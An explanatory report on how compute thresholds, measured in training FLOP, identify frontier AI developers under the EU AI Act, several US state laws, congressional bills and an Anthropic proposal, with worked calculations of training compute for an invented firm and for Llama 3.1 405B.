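# Compute thresholds for identifying frontier AI developers, and how compute is counted across owners

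## What a compute threshold is and why regulators use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law, bill or policy, above which an AI model or its developer faces extra duties. "Compute" means computing power. The duties can include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and securing it against theft. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) traces the first working example to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union put a threshold into its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York now have their own. According to Sexton's 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, training compute is the most common legal test for a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most advanced at a given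 time.

### Operations, speed and chips

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form much like scientific notation. An AI model is a very large set of numerical values, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

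FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed, while FLOP measures the total number of operations. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, FLOP/s to its speed, and a chip's advertised peak to the car's top speed. A chip's peak speed alone doesn't show how many operations it has performed.

Multiplying a chip's speed in FLOP/s by its running time in seconds gives the total FLOP it performs. Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, multiply this speed by the 604,800 seconds in a week and get 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (19 followed by 19 zeros) for one chip running for one week.

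Their calculation assumes that the chip runs at its peak speed all week, but in practice chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, a thousand A100s running for 30 days perform 1,000 × 312 trillion × 2,592,000 seconds × 0.4, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about thirty times higher, so the same chips would need about two and a half years to reach it.

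Large companies own chips of several generations, so a count of chips can be misleading. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a mixed stock as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. Three chips that each have a third of the H100's peak speed make one H100e. H100e measures only capacity, so a stock of 100,000 H100e is the same size whether its owner trains a model with it, answers customers' queries with it or leaves it idle.

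Developers could move some training to integer arithmetic, which a threshold set in floating-point operations would not count. The US order also counted integer operations, but the EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler would prefer the neutral word "operations", so that a change in number format does not take a model out of scope.

### Why compute came to stand in for capability

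Regulators would rather measure what a model can do or, better still, the harm it might cause. They settled on compute because researchers who trained models of many sizes found that a model's error falls predictably as compute, parameters and training data grow together. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws. The error, or "loss", measures how badly a model predicts data, and it is most informative when measured on data that the model did not see in training. Lower loss has tended to go with better results on exams and practical tasks. This link is looser than the one between compute and loss, though, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly and unexpectedly.

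The pattern mattered for policy because developers acted on it. According to figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The EU and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which is roughly a year and a half of growth at that rate.

Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from its design and the amount of data, and they have to do so anyway to book the chips. They can't test a model's abilities until it exists. A rule that depended on test results would therefore start too late for duties that matter most during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft.

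A high compute threshold also spares university groups and most start-ups the paperwork without a written exemption, because they cannot afford to train a model that crosses it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million, and for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they exclude staff and all computing before and after the main run.

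This last advantage fades as computation gets less expensive. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the price of a training run of fixed size will fall by 90% in about seven years, and a threshold that once covered only the richest developers will begin to cover those with ordinary budgets unless regulators update it.

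The alternatives to compute also have drawbacks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) stresses that a company has to be able to tell whether a rule applies to it. An unclear definition leads some firms to comply unnecessarily and others to break the law by accident. Parameter counts and training data size are as objective as compute, but compute tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate. Tests of ability come closer to what regulators care about, but evaluators have no standard set of them, small changes in a question's wording can shift the scores, and a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent. A developer could also hold down its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, whereas cutting training compute generally does make the model weaker, at least for a given design and training method.

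I would be wrong to read this as a claim that compute measures ability well.

The case for using compute is that regulators need a figure they can obtain early and check, and the other candidates are worse on both counts.

### Models, clusters and companies

Regulators can set a compute threshold for a model, a cluster or a company. A model's compute is the number of operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. A cluster is a group of chips that work as a single system, usually in one data centre, and its compute is its speed in FLOP/s. A company's compute is the stock of chips it controls, whatever it uses them for.

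Executive Order 14110 set one threshold for models and another for computing clusters. Heim and Koessler distinguish the cluster threshold from training thresholds because it applies to merely possessing hardware, which can be used to train new models or to run finished ones for customers.

Limits on models, clusters and companies can give different results for the same firm. Suppose the law sets limits of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of peak speed for a cluster and 50,000 chips for a company. An invented firm, Harrow, uses only chips that have the A100's peak speed and reach 40 per cent utilisation in training. The table gives three business plans for Harrow, each of which exceeds exactly one limit.

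| Harrow's plan | Largest training run | Fastest cluster | Chips controlled | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a large model for 120 days on 10,000 chips at one site | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10,000 | Model |
| Serve customers from one site with 40,000 chips, after training a small model for nine days on 10,000 of them | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 40,000 | Cluster |
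| Serve customers from six separate sites with 10,000 chips each, after training the same small model at one of them | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 60,000 | Company |

Harrow's large model passes the limit only because the firm runs the chips for four months. After 90 days, the total would have been 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the limit. The six-site plan gives Harrow more hardware than either of the other plans, but no single cluster fast enough or model large enough to count.

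Which limit makes sense depends on what the regulator is worried about. A regulator concerned about a new model's unknown abilities would naturally count the total compute used to train it, while hardware is more informative about who could begin such a training run next month. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers rather than particular models. They observe that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that more of what these systems can do comes from the computing power used to run them. A rule tied to the features of one model may also go out of date quickly.

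Their argument supports targeting companies, but it does not settle how to pick them. They could be chosen by chips or by money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework in June 2026 that would cover only firms that train very large models and also pass a financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a firm passes if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Harrow could pass or fail that test under any of its three plans.

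### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they still recommend using it. They reason that more compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the correlation between compute and risk is weaker still. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

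Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duty it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, not the compute figure, should then decide which lasting safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler accept a few precautions from the outset, such as stronger security, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The EU AI Act leaves room for this, since a provider whose model passes the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

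Pistillo and colleagues also argue that a threshold is a filter and a trigger for scrutiny, and that regulators need a way to update it. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so the two teams are not independent.

Regulators in other fields use thresholds in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site closely only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services. A large number of users means that a harm would reach many people, but it doesn't show that the platform is harmful.

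A compute threshold used as a filter can catch a harmless model by mistake. The tests that follow can correct this, though the developer loses some time and money. A dangerous model below the threshold triggers no tests, so the mistake may go unnoticed. The seriousness of this problem depends largely on whether the regulator has another way to bring such a model under the rules. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. Bullock and colleagues explain that compute was the only criterion for general-purpose models in the US order's interim definition, so a capable model that used less compute would have escaped the reporting requirement.

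Heim and Koessler would leave compute thresholds out of AI rules on hiring discrimination, copyright or liability for damage, because a small model can cause those harms as easily as a large one.

### Three accounting questions

Even if a compute threshold serves only as a modest filter, someone has to calculate how much computation the developer used. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring it. Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical while training runs grow fourfold a year. That is fair for following the trend, but the method can determine whether a developer within a few per cent of the threshold falls above or below it.

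Definitions differ on which compute counts toward the total. A model first goes through pre-training, the long main run on a broad body of data, and then through shorter stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. The EU AI Act refers to cumulative training compute, and its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

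Harrow might rent its 10,000 chips from a cloud company, share them with a partner or use chips owned by its parent company. The number of operations would be the same in each case, but a different company might have to report them.

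## How laws and bills use training compute to name frontier developers

Legislators who use a compute threshold first define a class of models by the number of operations used to train them, and then define which developers are responsible for those models, because a legal duty has to fall on a person or a company. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶, as do the two main bills in Congress. Most of the American rules add a revenue or spending test, which the EU does not have.

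### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The Act sets no compute figure for this class, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that pass 10²³ FLOP but can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider") must document it, inform the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

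The 10²⁵ figure helps identify a smaller class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or within two weeks of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

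The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a large effect on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation starting six months after the decision.

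Once a model is in the class, its provider must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The tests must include adversarial ones, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave. These duties do not depend on income, so a start-up with no sales would have the same duties as Google. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

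EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023, setting it just below a couple of models they already knew about. The Commission explained at the time that it would cover the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

### Where 10²⁶ came from

The American figure is a few weeks older. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached in October 2023. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the same number. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* analysis, the bill also required the computing to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, and it covered versions fine-tuned from a covered model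 with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. California kept 10²⁶ in a law passed a year later, although the federal order behind the figure was no longer in force (DLA Piper, 2025).

### California's two classes of developer

That later law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025. The policy database AGORA reproduces its text in *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million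 in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer, whatever its income, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, including details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

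Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in each transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

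The revenue test also affects enforcement. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and publishes nothing would break the law but would not face a fine under that clause.

The test counts gross revenue from any business, not only from AI. A small laboratory inside a supermarket group with billions in grocery sales would therefore be "large" as soon as it began training a frontier model, while an independent laboratory with ten times the compute and no sales would not. In the law's findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that models from such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

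### New York and Illinois

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act conflict because the governor signed two versions of it. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the December statute used compute-cost thresholds to define covered developers, while the agreed amendments would replace these with a $500 million revenue requirement. Under the December text, a developer was large if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models.

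Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They keep the 10²⁶ threshold for models but identify large developers by revenue instead of spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the new revenue threshold as identical to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

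New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will make rules under the Act and enforce it. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports that the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The Act can therefore cover a developer in another state that offers its model in New York.

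Illinois took California's definitions almost word for word. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026).

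Illinois adds a major duty that California does not impose, an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require one. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. The auditor must get the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

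California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported, as Illinois does. Davis Wright Tremaine also presents the Illinois requirement as going further than California's, which overstates the difference.

Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The state will publish the names of the developers that file, so the public should be able to see which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

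### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day SB 53 became law. The bill, S. 2938, covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system" trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It has no revenue test. It also does not require the system to be general-purpose, so a weather-forecasting model trained with that much compute would count.

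S. 2938 also defines "developer" unusually broadly, to include anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A company that only bought a model could therefore count as a developer under the bill, whereas the state laws apply to whoever trained the model.

Covered developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) page still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

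Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. A commentary on the draft, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, puts the thresholds at $50 million in prior-year revenue for a frontier developer and $500 million for a large one.

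A follow-up commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, identifies a weakness in this design, which is that a laboratory with rich investors and no revenue could train frontier models and owe nothing. The author calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

Obernolte and Trahan changed the test in the bill that followed in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its threshold is again 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, though the July text misprints the number as "10✖26". There are three classes of developer:

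- A frontier developer has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model. It would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. No revenue test applies.
- A large frontier developer, counted with its affiliates, also had more than $50 million in gross revenues and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. It would publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly independent audit.
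- For a very large frontier developer the amounts are more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. It would add continuous assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months.

*Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top class. The new bill only partly closes the loophole, although the paper says it does so fully because the lowest class has no minimum revenue. The large class requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion on training over three years and earned $20 million would still avoid the framework and the audit. Replacing "both" with "either" would cover that laboratory.

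Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would make every frontier developer liable to civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The bill is now H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* page showed it pending in committee in September 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October and was out of session until after the midterm elections.

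### Anthropic's lower number

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines the EU's compute threshold with a US-style financial test. It would cover developers of models that require more than 10²⁵ training FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because either amount is enough, a well-funded laboratory with no customers would be covered. The supermarket group's small laboratory would probably be exempt, since only AI revenue counts.

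The framework predicts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model will fall over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make more sense. In the meantime, covered developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator.

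Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it develops large models. Its own test would almost certainly cover Anthropic and its largest competitors, while smaller rivals would be exempt.

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's account of that report, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill represents the June framework's proposals. Under the draft, the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if catastrophic harm was both foreseeable and imminent, with the scale of harm set by the same figures as in SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion. It is too early to assume that the bill uses 10²⁵ as its compute threshold, because CNA gives no compute figure for the draft and Baker Botts bases its description of who is covered on the June framework.

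### When a company becomes a frontier developer, and whether it stops being one

A law that covers developers who have "initiated" training has to classify unfinished models, which may have used very little compute so far. California counts planned compute as well as compute already used. A person is a frontier developer if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the limit. A company that plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later decides to extend it past 10²⁶ would become a frontier developer when it changes the plan.

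Illinois and the FRONTIER Act leave out the words about intention. Both define a frontier model by the compute already used to train it, so on a strict reading no training run qualifies on its first day. A court might well decide that "initiated" has to cover runs planned to pass the limit, because the word would otherwise add very little. But a developer could argue that its duties began only when the count reached 10²⁶, and *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the FRONTIER Act roughly that way. The law firm Wiley summarises New York's definition of a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model. A summary can easily drop a few words, so this is weak evidence that New York excludes unfinished runs.

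Suppose Harrow, the invented firm, starts a training run on 1 March 2027 that will use 10²⁴ FLOP a day and 2 × 10²⁶ in total. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after ten days, passes 10²⁶ in early June and finishes in mid-September. Harrow earned $300 million in 2026 and will earn $700 million in 2027, and it has spent $1.2 billion on AI development over the past three years.

Under California's law, Harrow is a frontier developer on 1 March because of what it intends to do. It becomes a large one on 1 January 2028, when 2027 counts as the preceding calendar year. If it means to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10²⁵, which could be before March. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act by then, Harrow would become a frontier developer under it in March or June, depending on how a court read "initiated". Because Harrow already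 meets the revenue and spending tests, it would be large from the same date, seven to ten months earlier than under California's law.

An early date has a modest practical effect in California because the transparency report is not due until the developer releases the model. However, whistleblower protections start immediately, and a developer that keeps a frontier model for its own use must still report incidents.

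California's "has trained" has no end date, so a company that trained one frontier model and then turned to other work remains a frontier developer, though it has few duties if it releases nothing more. "Large" status can lapse, however. If Harrow's revenue dropped to $450 million in 2028, it would leave California's large class in January 2029. The FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month window that moves forward every month, which makes the status less sensitive to one bad year. The EU classifies the model, so a fall in sales doesn't end a provider's duties for an older model.

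### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's 10²⁵ threshold as training methods and hardware improve. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

No California official can change SB 53's definitions alone. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which need not adopt them. SB 53 directs the department to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

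The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold if cheaper hardware brought more ordinary developers over it, but would have to ask Congress to lower it.

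### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 appears to take a different approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the order's title as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The news outlet Roll Call reports that the order set up voluntary cyber reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, but does not say how the agencies decide which models qualify.

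Selecting models by tested cyber ability could give quite different results from using a compute threshold. It would include a small model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems and exclude a much larger one that wasn't. But an agency has to test a model to measure that ability, and under a voluntary scheme the developer can decline to submit it. A compute threshold with a duty to notify does not rely on voluntary cooperation, although the developer still supplies the compute figure.

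### The rules compared

The revenue and spending amounts below include affiliates in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule and status | Training compute | Money test | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk; 10²³ is an indicator for general-purpose models | None | Provider of the model | Notify within two weeks; test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
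| California SB 53, in force | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large: over $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | Whoever trained the model or began to | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: published risk framework, summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, effective 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large: same as California | Whoever trained the model | Large: published safety protocols, under rules from the Department of Financial Services |
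| Illinois SB 315, effective 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large: same as California | Whoever trains the model or begins to | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours. Large: disclosure statement from 2027, yearly audit from 2028 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), in committee at last report | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Whoever designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system | Federal testing before release; code, data and parameters on request |
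| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in committee at last report | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Whoever trained the model or began to | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: framework, registration, yearly audit. Very large: continuous outside assessment |
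| Anthropic's June 2026 framework, a proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Developer of the model | Risk tests, report every six months, independent evaluation |

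## How the computation behind one model is counted

A developer can work out its training compute from the chips it used or from the design of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods in an annex, and providers may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold but does not specify how to count compute, so developers have to choose their own method.

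### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method is the calculation that gave the total for a thousand A100s earlier, written as a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. If a developer mixes chips of different generations, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. If it adds chips partway through, it calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

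One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and has to guess the utilisation, which it puts at 50 per cent. This gives 200,000 × 3,600 × 300 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the 10²³ indicator for a general-purpose model. At 30 per cent utilisation, the result would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the indicator.

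### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a token takes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, in which the training software works out how each parameter contributed to the error. The Commission's general formula multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each. For a large dense transformer, it simplifies to:

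C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and a dense transformer uses every parameter for every token.

The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires across the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, the software multiplies the error by that same input to calculate how the parameter should change, and adds the result to a total for the current batch of text, which is two more. It also multiplies the error by the parameter to calculate how much error to pass back to the previous layer, and adds the result to another sum, bringing the total to six.

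A developer can also freeze some parameters, so that training leaves them unchanged. Meta did this when it taught a Llama language model to interpret images by training extra components around it. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) counts four operations instead of six for a frozen parameter, because the software skips the two that calculate how to change it. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Heim also co-wrote the earlier paper with Koessler.

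The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text, so the Commission limits the formula to "large" models, whose parameters must number significantly more than a twelfth of the tokens in the input. As written, this condition excludes almost no language models, because they have billions of parameters, and a twelfth of even a very long text of 131,072 tokens is only about 11,000. The Commission seems to have written "parameters" where it meant the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula compares the length of the text with the width.

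### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and it is now far from the frontier. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks it 162nd of 240 models on a general index of ability. The model is still a good example because enough information about it is public to try both methods.

Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives:

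6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Llama Team reports the same figure for pre-training.

For the hardware-based method, Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. That is about 78 days on 16,384 chips. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format. *Llama 3.1*, a page of notes on a talk by Pavan Balaji about Meta's infrastructure, lists speeds of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip for three training set-ups, or 38 to 43 per cent of the peak. With the middle speed of 400 trillion, the calculation is:

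30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware-based result is 17 per cent higher. The other two speeds give 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.8 × 10²⁵.

Attention explains part of the gap. Under Kaplan's approach, attention increases training compute by the length of the text divided by twelve times the model's width. Llama's width is 16,384, so the increase is about 4 per cent for an 8,192-token text and about 67 per cent for a 131,072-token text. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of pre-training and then moved to much longer ones. Erben and colleagues put the long texts at about 5 per cent of the training, and their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7 per cent above the simple formula. But conventions for counting attention vary. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for one 8,192-token text, which is 9 per cent above the formula even at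 this shorter length.

The hardware-based result is still 9 per cent above the detailed calculation. The chip time in the model card covers all the training, which may include stages after pre-training. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Chips also spend time on faults and restarts, but the same study's estimate of the utilisation lost to chip failures is also about 1 per cent. The average speed matters more, because the remaining gap would shrink to about 4 per cent if the chips averaged 380 trillion FLOP/s instead of 400 trillion.

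The two results are also not fully independent. NVIDIA calculates utilisation by dividing the operations that the model's design requires by the product of the number of chips, the time and the peak speed. The hardware-based formula then multiplies utilisation by the same three quantities, which gives the architecture-based count again. The results can differ only if the hardware-based count includes chip-hours outside the period in which the developer measured utilisation, or if the two methods count operations differently.

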